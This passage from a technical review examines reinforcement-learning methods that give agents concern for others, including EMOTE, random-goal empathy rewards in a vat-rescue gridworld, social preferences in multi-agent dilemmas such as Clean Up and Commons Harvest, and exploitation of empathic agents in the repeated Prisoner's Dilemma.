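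Such comparisons are unreliable because the program learns the other agent's values only by predicting its actions. Adding 100 to the value of every action in a state leaves the predictions unchanged, but it makes the other agent look far better off in that state and changes the inferred rewards. The ghost's inferred reward was −290 for being harmed, which makes sense, but an ordinary step was almost as bad, at −257.

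In two further worlds, the learner and another agent collected pellets of different colours, and only the learner could open a door, losing 1 point if it did. In the first world the other agent was behind the door, and in the second only one of its pellets was. Sympathetic learners finished their own task and usually opened the door, though somewhat less often in the second world. The inferred reward for an open door was 10.8 in the first world and −2.3 in the second. In the second, the other agent might be far away when the door opened and benefit only much later, which obscured the connection between the open door and the benefit.

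A robot using this method could notice that the cat leaves the socket and heads for the bowl. But the method assumes that both agents' rewards depend on the same list of events, with different weights. If the designer left drinking off the list because robots don't drink, the robot would have to attribute the cat's behaviour to another event on the list.

### Redrawing the scene

The same researchers and a colleague then combined projection with observation. *EMOTE* (Senadeera, Karimpanal George and colleagues, 2023) uses the learner's own values to explain the other agent's actions, but first has a network redraw what the other agent sees. In the paper's example, the learner likes green pellets and the other agent likes red ones. A red pellet lies to the left and a green one below. The other agent goes left, although the learner would have gone down. The "imagination network" swaps the two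 colours, so in the redrawn scene, called the empathetic state, the learner would go left too. The program then uses the learner's value for going left in the redrawn scene as its estimate of the other agent's value for going left in the real one.

Training the imagination network minimises a loss with two parts:

loss = (1 − δ) × action error + δ × difference between the scenes

The action error is large when the learner, faced with the redrawn scene, would not do what the other agent did. The second part keeps the changes to the scene small, and δ sets the balance between the two parts. Without the second part, the network could invent any scene that gave the right action. The learner would go left for a green pellet either one or three steps to the left, for example, but the nearer pellet is worth more. Senadeera and colleagues say that EMOTE infers a unique reward, but this depends on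 how well the second part selects among such scenes.

In one of their games, training keeps δ at 1 until the network can reproduce the original scene. The learner therefore starts with Bussmann and colleagues' assumption that the other agent shares its goals, and revises it where the other agent's actions contradict it.

The 2024 conference version of *EMOTE* reports tests in four two-agent games. In two of them, stepping on a button opens a door for the other agent. In the remaining two, the other agent can harm the learner until the learner steps on a button, which reverses their roles for a limited time. During that time, the learner earns 10 points for harming the other agent. One version of EMOTE redraws each cell separately and another redraws the whole view. The table compares both versions with a selfish learner, the earlier sympathy method, and a hand-written swap of pellet colours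 that also hides the button. The figures are percentages of episodes.

| Game and outcome | Selfish | Sympathy | EMOTE, by cell | EMOTE, whole view | Hand-written swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other agent behind door: door opened | 44 | 99 | 99 | 83 | 100 |
| One of its pellets behind door: door opened | 9 | 17 | 40 | 38 | 19 |
| Both collect pellets: other harmed | 50 | 45 | 24 | 17 | 10 |
| Both collect pellets: learner wins | 46 | 26 | 40 | 41 | 34 |
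| Other only hunts: other harmed | 29 | 12 | 10 | 12 | 3 |
| Other only hunts: learner wins | 73 | 31 | 44 | 47 | 33 |

Many of these figures have an uncertainty of 10 to 15 points either way, so the smaller differences mean little. EMOTE's clearest advantage over the sympathy method is in the game where both agents collect pellets and can harm each other. The sympathy method inferred no negative reward for being harmed there, so its learner had little reason to avoid harming the other agent. Opening the door did not reduce the learner's success at its own task, but sparing a hunter did. Against an agent that only hunted, the selfish learner won 73 per cent of games and the EMOTE learners fewer than half.

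In the second row, the hand-written swap led the learner to open the door only half as often as EMOTE did, even though the swap was supposed to represent the other agent's wants correctly. EMOTE sometimes redrew the button as one of the learner's own pellets, because the other agent walked towards the door just behind the button. The other agent had no use for the button, but if the learner took it to be valuable to the other agent, the learner would have had an extra reason to step on it, which opened the door. EMOTE may therefore have produced more help partly because it misrepresented what the other agent wanted.

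The redrawn scenes are easier for people to inspect than a list of action values. In the first of the two harmful games, the cell-by-cell version redrew the button's status, where 1 means on, as 0.76 on average when the button was off and 0.24 when it was on. This fits the reversal of roles, since the other agent flees when the button is on, much as the learner does when it is off.

In another game, the learner could trample the pellets of two other agents on the way to its own. A selfish learner consumed an average of 2.38 of one agent's pellets and 1.66 of the other's per game, and won 95 per cent of games. With the whole-view version of EMOTE, the learner consumed 1.75 and 1.08, the same as with a hand-written swap, and still won 93 per cent. With the inverse method behind the sympathy agent, it consumed 1.87 and 1.33 and won 87 per cent. The uncertainties are about 0.3 pellets, so EMOTE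 has at most a slight advantage over the inverse method.

With EMOTE, the robot could redraw the cat's water bowl as a wall socket and so understand why the cat goes there, but it would still be guessing how much the cat cares. Senadeera and colleagues assume that everything one agent values has a counterpart that the other values to a similar degree. The robot might therefore see a mildly thirsty cat as being as desperate as it would be itself with a dying battery. They acknowledge that the method struggles when there is no counterpart, for example when the learner collects objects and the other agent wants to explore. Each additional agent needs its own imagination network, and the learner needs access to what the others observe and do.

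### Valuing the other's options

*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the question of what the other agent wants. Its experiments draw on a Chinese story in which the young Sima Guang smashes a large water vat to save a child who has fallen in. On a seven-by-five grid, the agent earns 1 point for reaching a goal and loses 0.01 per step. It can smash any vats next to it, and some layouts have a person inside a vat. Neither smashing a vat nor rescuing a person changes the task reward.

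The agent learns 30 extra value functions, each for a random reward function that it never actually pursues. Together they measure how well placed it would be for a wide range of possible goals. If the agent walks into a vat, it stays stuck until the episode ends, so it learns from experience that a vat puts most goals out of reach. It then applies the same 30 functions to the person's position, comparing each action a with doing nothing, written ∅:

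R_emp = average of [Q_i(s_other, a) − Q_i(s_other, ∅)]

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there were only two imaginary goals. If the agent did nothing, the person's position would be worth 3 for the first goal and 2 for the second. If it smashed the vat, the position would be worth 8 and 5. The empathy reward for smashing would be the average gain, (5 + 3)/2 = 4.

A second term, R_nse, penalises side effects. It averages the losses that an action causes in the agent's own 30 values and ignores the gains. The agent trains a DQN on the task reward plus a multiple of R_emp minus a multiple of R_nse. The table gives the results over the last 100 of 10,000 training episodes. Tong and colleagues report using six random seeds.

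| Layout | Rescued, task reward only | Rescued, all terms | Vats left, task reward only | Vats left, all terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vat in the way, empty | – | – | 3.8% | 99.2% |
| Vat in the way, person inside | 98.7% | 99.8% | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Person in a vat to one side | 0% | 99.8% | 100% | 0.2% |
| C-shaped, no person | – | – | 49.9% | 66.6% |
| C-shaped, person inside a vat | 0.3% | 99.5% | 50.2% | 50.2% |
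| Rescue needs a detour | 3.5% | 99.7% | 97.3% | 51.9% |

When the vat stood in its way, the agent with no empathy term rescued the person 98.7 per cent of the time, because smashing the vat gave it a shortcut. The layout with a person off to one side is a much better test, because there the agent gains nothing for itself by smashing the vat. With only the side-effect penalty added, the agent almost never rescued anyone, and with only the empathy term added, it smashed empty vats that blocked its path.

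Tong and colleagues state that the full agent avoids smashing vats when nobody is trapped. This holds in the simplest layout, but in the C-shaped one the agent had smashed a third of the vats on average by the end. This could be because it took a shortcut through half the vats in four of six runs and left them all intact in the other two, but the published averages cannot confirm this.

Tong and colleagues also trained Empathic DQN on these layouts. It rescued people whose vats were near its route but did poorly when the rescue required a detour. They conclude that its capacity for empathy is too weak. The training target offers a more specific explanation. It includes the value of the other's position only in the state immediately after the action. For a person in a vat, that value changes when the vat breaks but not when the agent takes a step closer. The selfish network Q estimates the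 value of everything after that, and it gives no credit for a rescue several steps later. The agent therefore has a reason to smash a vat beside it but no reason to approach one across the grid. Tong and colleagues' method and the sympathy method both put empathy into the reward, so training also credits the earlier steps that led to the rescue.

The agent does not infer any beliefs or intentions, although Tong and colleagues describe their method as theory of mind. The person in the vat never moves, and the agent can see the whole grid. Methods that learn preferences from behaviour would fail here, because someone who cannot act reveals none. Tong and colleagues' agent can still recognise that such a person has few options.

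Random goals would work less well with the thirsty cat. The robot would no longer favour the socket over the bowl, but it would have no particular reason to bring the cat to water. If the cat had climbed into a box to sleep, the robot might break the box open to give the cat more options. In Tong and colleagues' layouts, the people in the vats need rescuing, so the experiments do not test whether the agent can recognise someone who would rather stay put.

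## Can empathy sustain cooperation in groups of learners?

When a whole group learns at once, rather than one agent beside a partner with a fixed rule, the agents that take on unrewarded work may end up doing all of it because the others leave it to them. Mohamed and colleagues studied this problem in three simulated games. Agents that estimated each other's rewards and gave them weight learned to cooperate in all three, but the burden often fell on the same few agents.

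### Volunteering, cleaning and restraint

All three games are sequential social dilemmas. Escape Room, which comes from *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020), has N agents and a closed door. At each step, an agent can stay where it is, pull a lever or go to the door. Pulling the lever costs 1 point. If at least M agents pull it in the same step, the door opens and every agent at the door earns 10. Mohamed and colleagues set M to half the group, rounded up, so in a group of five, three agents have to pull while the other two leave. The best possible total is

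10(N − M) − M = 10(5 − 3) − 3 = 17

The game is easier when fewer agents have to pull the lever. In *IQ-Flow* (2023), a group of five needs only two pullers, and the best total is 10(5 − 2) − 2 = 28. In either version, pulling the lever benefits only the agents at the door, so selfish learners don't pull it and earn nothing.

In the game Clean Up, agents have to work to keep their food supply growing. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) describes a field of apples worth 1 point each and a separate body of water that slowly fills with waste. The more waste there is, the fewer apples grow, and beyond a certain level none grow. Cleaning earns no points and takes an agent away from the apples. Each agent therefore does best by eating while the others clean, but if none of them clean, waste builds up until the apples stop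 growing.

Agents need restraint in Commons Harvest, a game that builds on *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017). Apples grow back faster when there are more apples nearby, and a patch with none left never recovers. A single remaining apple is enough for the whole patch to grow back eventually, according to *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025). But an agent that leaves the last apple gives up a point, and another agent may eat that apple a moment later. Agents can also fire a beam that takes 1 point from the shooter and 50 from the agent it hits.

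### Three social preferences

The reward from a single step reveals little about how well an agent is doing, because agents eat at different moments. Hughes and colleagues therefore keep a running total for each agent, in which older rewards fade:

x_i(t) = d·x_i(t−1) + r_i(t)

Here r_i is agent i's reward and d is a number below 1. At each step, agent i receives its own reward plus a social term that depends on everyone's running totals. Mohamed and colleagues compare three such terms:

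Benevolence: α × (average of the others' totals)

Social value orientation: α × (cos φ × own total + sin φ × average of the others' totals)

Inequity aversion: −α/(N−1) × Σ max(x_j − x_i, 0) − β/(N−1) × Σ max(x_i − x_j, 0)

The sums in the last formula run over all the other agents. In inequity aversion, α sets how much an agent dislikes being behind the others, and β sets how much it dislikes being ahead. Hughes and colleagues compare these dislikes to envy and guilt. This β is unrelated to the β in Empathic DQN. In social value orientation, the angle φ sets the balance between self and others. At 0° the agent counts only its own total, and at 45° it weights the two totals in the social term equally.

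Suppose an agent has a total of 6 and the other two have 2 and 7. Benevolence with α = 0.1 adds 0.1 × 4.5 = 0.45 to its reward. Social value orientation with the same α and an angle of 45° adds about 0.74. Inequity aversion with α = 0.1 and β = 0.2 subtracts 0.05 for being 1 point behind one agent and 0.4 for being 4 points ahead of the other. A benevolent agent gains whenever another agent does, but an inequity-averse agent gains only if the other was behind. An inequity-averse agent can also close a gap by eating less or by making a richer agent poorer.

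Hughes and colleagues demonstrated both sides of inequity aversion, to being ahead and to being behind, in small games for two agents in separate rooms. In one game, an agent could press a button that sent its remaining apples to the other room. Agents averse to being ahead pressed it significantly more often than selfish agents did, although this could only lower their own reward. This fits the first section's definition of helping. In another game, the button destroyed the apples of a neighbour that had more. Agents averse to being behind pressed it, although it only narrowed the gap and gained them nothing else.

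### What groups did when they could read each other's rewards

In early versions of these preferences, the other agents' rewards came straight from the simulator. Hughes and colleagues found that when groups of five agents averse to being ahead played Clean Up, two of the five came to do most of the cleaning. In a version of the harvest game, a single agent averse to being behind could make the group's harvesting more sustainable by fining agents that took too much, though the group lost much of its reward to the fines.

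The preferences also made learning easier, apart from any change in what the agents valued. In both games, greed brings reward at once and the damage comes later, so a learner has trouble connecting the two. An agent averse to being ahead receives a penalty as soon as it pulls ahead. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the social part of the reward, its benefit disappeared.

McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, used a different formula for social value orientation:

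U = r − w·|θ_target − θ|, with θ = arctan(others' average reward / own reward)

The agent aims for a particular ratio between its own reward and the others' average reward, expressed as an angle θ. If it earns 6 and the others average 4.5, θ is about 37°, and an agent with a target of 45° receives a small penalty. The angle would be the same if everyone earned half as much, so the penalty depends on how the reward is divided and not on the total.

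Groups in which every agent had a target of 90°, the most altruistic setting, produced far more than selfish groups, but a few agents received most of the reward. Every agent's target favored rewards for the others, but some agents still had to eat the apples. On a scale where 1 means equal rewards, these groups scored 0.29 in the harvest game and 0.41 in Clean Up. Mixed groups with an average target of 75° scored 0.76 and 0.87. McKee and colleagues credit the diversity of the mixed groups, but they trained no uniform group at 75°, so the milder altruism could also explain the difference. At 45°, where they trained both kinds, the mixed groups produced only slightly more than the uniform ones.

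### Empathy that follows similar fortunes

In these designs, the weight on others stays fixed during training. Chen and Wang (2019), in *Reaching Cooperation using Emerging Empathy and Counter-empathy*, let it change with experience. They suppose that empathy grows between individuals whose fortunes rise and fall together, as in a group of hunters, and turns into its opposite between competitors. Their agents rescale all rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and compare their recent histories:

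λ_ij = 1 − (2/√(w_e + 1)) × ‖X_i − X_j‖

X_i and X_j list the two agents' rewards over the last w_e + 1 rounds, and the bars denote the ordinary distance between the lists. The weight λ is 1 when the lists match and −1 when they are as different as possible. Agent i maximises the weighted sum of all the agents' rewards, and its own reward always has a weight of 1.

Two rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma show how this works with w_e = 1, the value Chen and Wang used. The payoffs of 0, 1, 3 and 5 become 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1. If both agents cooperate twice, their histories match and each scores 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. An agent that defects twice against a cooperator scores 1 − 0 = 1, so it would do better by cooperating. The cooperator scores 0 − 1 = −1 and would do better by defecting too, since mutual defection scores 0.4. The changing weight therefore makes matching the partner's choice the best strategy.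 In the experiments, two of these agents soon learned to cooperate, while two ordinary learners mostly defected.

However, the formula depends on similarity and does not account for need. If one agent has earned 1 in each recent round and the other 0, λ is −1, so the first agent loses utility when the second begins to gain, at least until their rewards converge. A well-fed Possessor with this rule would start out hostile to a starving Partner, which is close to the reverse of empathic concern.

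The rule did produce equality in Chen and Wang's other games. In a hunting game, strong agents teamed up with weak ones, whereas ordinary learners teamed up with agents of their own strength. Two mixed teams earn 4 each, while the unmixed teams earn 6 and 2, so mixing evened out the rewards without increasing the total. In the Ultimatum Game, one agent proposes how to divide 10 units and the other can refuse, which leaves both with nothing. Two empathic agents settled on an even split. Chen and Wang attribute this to counter-empathy, which makes a responder prefer nothing to a share smaller than the proposer's, so its refusals force the proposer to offer more. The even split is therefore weak evidence that the proposer cares about the responder.

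Chen and Wang call the assumption that every agent can observe the others' rewards "a critical obstacle" to using their method in actual systems.

### Estimating what others earn

Mohamed and colleagues remove this assumption with the reward models introduced in the first section. Agent i trains a model f_i on its own history to predict the reward from what it observed before an action, o, the action itself, a, and what it observed afterwards, o′. It minimises

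½ × average of (f_i(o, a, o′) − r_i)²

The agent then feeds another agent's observations and action into the same model. If eating an apple has always brought it 1 point, it estimates that agent j gets about 1 point for eating one. An agent that settles into cleaning might forget what apples are worth, so each agent also keeps training on up to 2,048 of its own stored steps that brought a nonzero reward.

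The estimates enter learning in one of two ways. Self-referenced reward, or SRR, adds the social term to the agent's reward, with estimated totals in place of true ones. Self-referenced advantage, or SRA, leaves the reward alone and changes the learning rule. All the agents learn by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that makes an action more likely if things then go better than the agent expected. The difference between outcome and expectation is the advantage. For a benevolent agent, SRA replaces its own advantage with

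own score + α × (average of the others' scores)

The agent's own score is its standardised advantage. It scores another agent by applying its reward model and its own value function from the other's position, much as in Empathic DQN. Suppose an agent in Escape Room pulls the lever, its own score is −0.2 and the others' scores average 0.5. With α = 3, the setting Mohamed and colleagues used for five agents, the combined score is −0.2 + 3 × 0.5 = 1.3, so the agent becomes more likely to pull the lever again.

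A running total includes only past rewards, which is a problem in Clean Up. An agent that has just cleaned the river looks poor, although apples are about to grow. Mohamed and colleagues therefore add a look-ahead to some SRR agents:

x_ij = estimated total of agent j + k·V_i(o_j′)

V_i(o_j′) is the value agent i would expect if it were in agent j's position, and k is a constant that puts this value on the same scale as the total. Suppose an eater has a total of 5 and a cleaner has 0, but the scaled value is 4 for the eater and 8 for the cleaner. Adding the scaled values to the totals reduces the gap from 5 to 1, so an eater averse to being ahead has much less reason to stop eating.

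### Three agents at the lever

Mohamed and colleagues tuned the settings for each type of agent on three random seeds, then trained the agents from scratch on eight new seeds. The table gives average results for the settings that scored highest in tuning. "Total" is the sum of all agents' returns in an episode.

| Agents | Escape Room, total | Clean Up, total | Clean Up, Nash welfare | Clean Up, poorest agent | Commons Harvest, total |
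|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No social preference | −0.3 | 248 | 37 | 5 | 211 |
| True rewards, benevolence | 17.0 | 1,530 | 70 | 0 | 657 |
| True rewards, social value orientation | 14.9 | 1,405 | 65 | 5 | 744 |
| True rewards, inequity aversion | 17.0 | 964 | 178 | 96 | −1,935 |
| SRA, benevolence | 15.7 | 1,286 | 214 | 83 | 416 |
| SRA, social value orientation | 4.7 | 1,205 | 210 | 84 | 213 |
| SRR with look-ahead, inequity aversion | 17.0 | 1,353 | 270 | 252 | 271 |

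In Escape Room, three types of agent reached a total reward of 17 on every seed, including one type that never saw another agent's reward. Benevolent SRA agents averaged 15.7 because one run only partly succeeded. The average's confidence interval and the group's Nash welfare are both consistent with seven runs at 17 and one at 7, which is the total when three agents pull the lever, one leaves and one does neither.

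SRA earned 0 with inequity aversion. When inequity aversion is part of the reward, an agent loses points for being ahead and can learn to avoid it. In SRA, being ahead only shifts weight from the agent's own score to the others', so the agent isn't penalised for staying ahead. Without the look-ahead, SRR agents with benevolence or social value orientation never pulled the lever, so nobody reached an open door and their reward models never learned the reward for leaving.

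In successful groups, the same two agents earned 10 in every episode and the same three lost 1. If everyone had been selfish, those three would have earned 0. Their loss is lasting and nobody repays it, so their behaviour meets the first section's test for altruism. It does so only because the designer changed what they learn from.

To spread the burden, Mohamed and colleagues gave each agent a ledger of everyone's estimated returns over past episodes. An agent that has been ahead of the others gets less credit for its own gains. With the ledger, inequity-averse SRR agents shared the lever on all eight seeds, and even the worst-off agent gained 1.27 points per episode. The total fell to 13.1 because the agents had no way to agree on whose turn it was. In the five-agent ledger runs they analysed, each agent pulled at the first step with probability about 0.35. If agents choose independently,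 the probability that exactly three of the five pull is 10 × 0.35³ × 0.65² = 0.18, which matches the observed share.

### Eaters and cleaners

The benevolent agents with true rewards produced the 1,530 apples in Clean Up by splitting into eaters and cleaners. The two poorest agents did 96 per cent of the cleaning, and the poorest earned nothing. The richest ate a third of the apples and did almost no cleaning. A benevolent agent's objective doesn't discourage this arrangement, because it includes the others' average reward but not how that reward is distributed among them.

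Inequity-averse SRR agents with the look-ahead produced 1,353 apples, about 12 per cent fewer than the benevolent group, and divided them almost evenly. The two poorest of the five agents did 51 per cent of the cleaning, against an equal share of 40 per cent. Nash welfare, which equals the average return when everyone earns the same, was 270, almost exactly a fifth of the total, compared with 70 for the benevolent group. The confidence intervals for the two totals overlap (1,260 to 1,446 for the inequity-averse group and 1,241 to 1,819 for the benevolent one), so the loss of output is uncertain, but the difference in fairness is much too large to be chance.

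Fairness depended on the agents' preference and where it entered the learning process, not just on whether they could see each other's rewards. Benevolent SRR agents also estimated each other's rewards, yet they left their poorest member with nothing.

The look-ahead may also explain why inequity-averse SRR agents produced more than those given true rewards (1,353 compared with 964). Only the SRR agents had it in this comparison, and it roughly doubled their output, so without it they would have produced less than the agents with true rewards. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that true rewards make a cleaner look too far behind, but they acknowledge that they have not tested this explanation directly.

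### More apples for one agent

True rewards had the clearest advantage over estimated ones in Commons Harvest. Benevolent agents that read the true rewards produced 657 points, compared with 416 for benevolent SRA agents and 211 for selfish ones. Mohamed and colleagues found that rewards were hardest to estimate in this game. The reward model relied on image features that the network had learned for choosing actions, and the 50-point beam penalty dominated its training.

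However, about 560 of the 657 points went to a single agent, and the poorest got less than 1. The SRA group was less unequal, but its poorest agent earned only 8.5, compared with 28 for the poorest agent in a selfish group. Cooperation raised the total in both cases but left some agents worse off than they would have been in a selfish group.

Inequity aversion with true rewards failed badly. Agents averse to being behind had a reason to fire the beam at richer ones, which pushed the average total down to −1,935. The result varied greatly between seeds.

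In Commons Harvest, a control group of agents had a social value orientation of 0°, which only rescales an agent's own reward and uses no information about the others. These agents produced 302 points, more than the inequity-averse SRR agents, and had the highest Nash welfare of any type in this game. Rescaling the reward can therefore improve learning by itself, so a gain over selfish agents in this game does not prove that concern for others caused it. Benevolent SRA agents produced more than the control group, at 416 points, but the confidence intervals overlap.

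### How much of this is empathy?

The agents estimate each other's circumstances from events such as eating an apple or standing at an open door. They display no emotion, so unlike Yoshida and Man's Possessor, they have no expressions to decode. In the main experiments, where all the agents have the same reward function, the estimate serves the same purpose as reading the reward from the simulator. Using the estimate makes the method more realistic but gives the agents no new reason to cooperate.

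That reason comes from the social term. The designers chose its form and searched for weights that worked, trying 108 settings for five agents in Clean Up alone. Weights that work in one group may not work in another. With two agents in Escape Room, 7 of 16 self-referenced designs came within 10 per cent of the best total, but only 2 or 3 did in groups of five or more. Benevolent SRA agents earned nothing in groups of twelve. SRA does particularly badly in large groups because it averages over all the other agents, so the benefit to any one of them counts for less.

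The agents also use empathy only during training. A trained agent chooses its actions from its own observations and no longer estimates the others' rewards. It cleans the river because cleaning in similar situations benefited the group during training. If its usual behaviour harmed the others in a new situation, it could not detect the harm unless training continued. These experiments also don't show what happens when one member of the group has no social preference.

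### Seeing only part of the map

In the main experiments, every agent saw the whole map. Mohamed and colleagues also trained agents that saw only a 15-by-15 window around themselves. Each agent still received the others' observations during training, but these now showed views of the map that it might never have seen itself.

Benevolent SRA agents without memory continued to cooperate and produced about 1,280 apples in Clean Up. Inequity-averse SRR agents with the look-ahead, which had shared the work evenly, now produced none. Their estimates of past rewards were still very accurate, correlating with the true values at 0.98 to 0.99, but the look-ahead caused them to fail. When Mohamed and colleagues removed it, the SRR agents recovered slightly, to 111 apples. When they added it to inequity-averse agents with true rewards, output fell from 573 apples to none.

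Each agent's value function had learned how much different views were worth to that agent, and its estimates were poor when another agent's surroundings were unfamiliar. An agent could therefore know exactly how much reward another had received and still misjudge how much the other would receive later. If it wrongly concluded that it was ahead, it had a reason to stop eating. Benevolent SRA agents also apply their value function to others' views, but errors there only add noise to the learning signal and do not create an apparent gap between agents that they try to close.

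### When an apple is worth more to some agents

Mohamed and colleagues also tested agents whose own rewards are a poor guide to the rewards of others. They raised the reward for eating an apple from 1 point to 2 for two of the five agents in Clean Up and left it at 1 for the rest. When an agent that earns 1 point sees one that earns 2 eat an apple, it credits the other with only 1 point.

In this case, a benevolent group would produce the most reward by leaving more apples to the agents that value them most, while an inequity-averse group would give those agents fewer so that everyone earned the same reward. No group did either. High-value agents ate about as many apples as the others and earned about twice as much, even in groups that could read the true rewards.

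The self-referenced agents again divided the returns more evenly. With inequity aversion, their poorest agent earned 224 points, compared with 117 when agents could see true rewards. With benevolence, it earned 101, compared with 1. But the experiment cannot show whether projecting one's own tastes does harm, because the agents that could see the difference in value did not act on it. Mohamed and colleagues suggest a stricter test in which agents with true rewards are strongly averse to being ahead, so they would respond to the difference.

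Even then, every agent would like apples. Some agents differ more than that, such as a robot that needs a wall socket and a cat that needs water. To handle such differences, Mohamed and colleagues propose, but have not built, an agent that starts with its own reward model and corrects it by watching what others choose, much as Kuhn and colleagues did with goals.

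## When is an empathic agent exploited, and can it protect itself?

The groups in the previous section consisted of agents with the same kind of social preference, but an agent that gives weight to others may also meet a partner that gives none back. Such a partner can keep taking what the agent gives without feigning distress or deceiving it in any other way. Albarracin and colleagues measured the resulting loss in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Other researchers have tried to prevent this loss by making an agent's generosity depend on how its partner behaves.

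### How much concern does cooperation take?

In active inference, an agent uses a probabilistic model of its world to choose the actions with the lowest expected free energy. This quantity is lower for actions that are likely to bring preferred outcomes or useful information, so the agent does not need the separate exploration bonus that an agent maximising only expected reward would need.

In Albarracin and colleagues' experiments, the difference is small. The expected free energy G is the expected payoff with its sign reversed, and agents that learn about their partner add a term for what an action would reveal about the partner's concern for others. Each agent minimises

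G_social = (1 − λ)·G_self + λ·G_other

The amount of concern that makes cooperation worthwhile follows from the payoffs given in the first section (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 and 0 if only one defects). If the partner cooperates with probability q, the agent expects 3q from cooperating and 5q + (1 − q) = 1 + 4q from defecting, so cooperation costs it 1 + q. The partner expects 3q + 5(1 − q) = 5 − 2q if the agent cooperates and 1 − q if it defects, a gain of 4 − q. Leaving out the information term, the weighted advantage of cooperating is

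λ(4 − q) − (1 − λ)(1 + q) = 5λ − (1 + q)

Cooperation is therefore better when 5λ exceeds 1 + q.

| Partner's move | Agent gives up | Partner gains | Cooperating is better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain to cooperate | 2 | 3 | λ > 0.4 |
| Certain to defect | 1 | 4 | λ > 0.2 |

An agent needs less concern for its partner (a lower λ) to cooperate with a defector than with a cooperator, because a defector gains more from the agent's cooperation and the agent gives up less. At λ = 0.3, the agent should cooperate with a partner that is sure to defect and defect against one that is sure to cooperate. Above λ = 0.4, it best meets its own objective by cooperating with everyone.

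### Equal and unequal partners

When both agents had the same λ, mutual cooperation rose steeply between 0.3 and 0.5. The table gives the share of rounds in which both cooperated, averaged over 20 runs of 100 rounds. The last column is a check on the threshold formula, calculated by assuming that each agent predicts its partner's cooperation rate correctly and cooperates with probability σ(4(5λ − 1 − q)), where σ is the sigmoid and the factor of 4 sets how consistently agents choose the better action.

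| λ of both agents | Agents learn about partner | No learning about partner | Calculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.195 | 0.015 | 0.250 |
| 0.4 | 0.530 | 0.285 | 0.547 |
| 0.5 | 0.829 | 0.829 | 0.833 |
| 0.7 | 0.991 | 0.997 | 0.995 |

The calculation nearly matches the results for agents that learn, so a single inequality and some noise explain most of the pattern. Learning about the partner mattered only near the threshold.

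Pairs of agents that learned about each other but had no concern for each other (λ = 0) never cooperated in the same round, and both defected in 96 per cent of rounds. Pairs that learned in the same way but had λ = 0.6 cooperated in 95 per cent of rounds.

The threshold is less certain when the two agents have different values of λ. Albarracin and colleagues held one agent at λ = 0.7, where it almost always cooperates, and varied the other. In one set of runs without learning, the pair cooperated in 1.8 per cent of rounds when the other agent's λ was 0.2 and in 46.9 per cent when it was 0.4, which fits the threshold for an agent whose partner is certain to cooperate. Another set, apparently with the same settings, gave 49 per cent at 0.2. That would fit an agent that expects its partner to defect, but the paper does not reconcile the two results.

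The result for a very unequal pair is much clearer. An agent with λ = 0.6 earned an average of 4.99 points less per round than a selfish partner, out of a possible gap of 5. The gap was the same whether or not the selfish partner learned about its opponent, so it did not need to understand the empathic agent to exploit it.

### Why doesn't better prediction protect the agent?

An agent can foresee exploitation and still keep cooperating. In a further test, Albarracin and colleagues paired an agent at λ = 0.6 with a partner that always defected. The agent's forecasts were almost perfect, with a Brier score of 0.001 (the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, where 0 is perfect), but it earned 0 points per round while its partner earned 5.

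The threshold explains why predicting a defector more accurately gives the agent more reason to cooperate. As the agent becomes surer that its partner will defect, q falls towards 0 and the advantage of cooperating, 5λ − 1 − q, rises from 1 to 2.

The agent's own objective also gives it no reason to avoid being exploited. A round in which the partner exploits it is worth 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 5 = 3, the same as a round of mutual cooperation, while mutual defection is worth only 1. The loss appears only in the agent's individual payoff, which is 0 in every round, and its partner has no incentive to change. One could still defend the agent's choice, since the pair earns 5 points between them instead of the 2 they would earn by both defecting.

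Planning ahead helps only if the partner responds to what the agent does. The tit-for-tat strategy cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Against it, an agent with λ = 0.3 that considered only the current round cooperated 47.0 per cent of the time. When the agent looked two rounds ahead, it cooperated 94.7 per cent of the time, and its average payoff rose from 2.37 to 2.93, because it could expect tit-for-tat to return its cooperation in the next round.

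This effect doesn't depend on concern for the partner. A selfish agent that plans two rounds at a time and has just cooperated with tit-for-tat earns 3 + 5 = 8 if it cooperates and then defects, but only 5 + 1 = 6 if it defects twice. So it cooperates first, and because it makes a new plan every round, it never reaches the planned defection. Albarracin and colleagues report this planning test only for λ = 0.3, but they suggest that patient self-interest might partly substitute for empathy in richer settings.

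Planning further ahead does not change how an agent behaves against a partner that always defects, because every future round presents the same choice. An agent at λ = 0.6 keeps giving. When two agents had equal λ and neither responded much to the other's last move, planning slightly reduced cooperation near the threshold. At λ = 0.4, mutual cooperation fell from 0.529 to 0.461 when one agent planned three rounds ahead.

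### Withdrawing concern

The agent needs a λ below 0.2 to refuse a persistent defector and above 0.4 to cooperate reliably with a cooperator. Albarracin and colleagues propose adjusting λ to the partner's inferred disposition but have not built such an agent. The simplest version would set λ to 0.6 after the partner cooperates and to 0.1 after it defects. Apart from random errors, this agent would play tit-for-tat, cooperating after cooperation and defecting after defection, so its empathy would be indistinguishable from reciprocity in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

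This protection makes cooperation vulnerable to mistakes. If two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and one defects by accident, the other retaliates in the next round, and they can keep taking turns defecting. Albarracin and colleagues found that pairs with a fixed λ of 0.7 soon returned to cooperation after isolated defections, because neither agent's concern depended on the other's last move. Under a less abrupt rule, an agent would tolerate a few defections before responding.

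Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, tested such a rule. Their agent knows only its own reward and values its partner's position by swapping roles, much like Empathic DQN in the fifth section:

Q_C = Q(own action, partner's action) + α·Q(predicted partner's action, own action)

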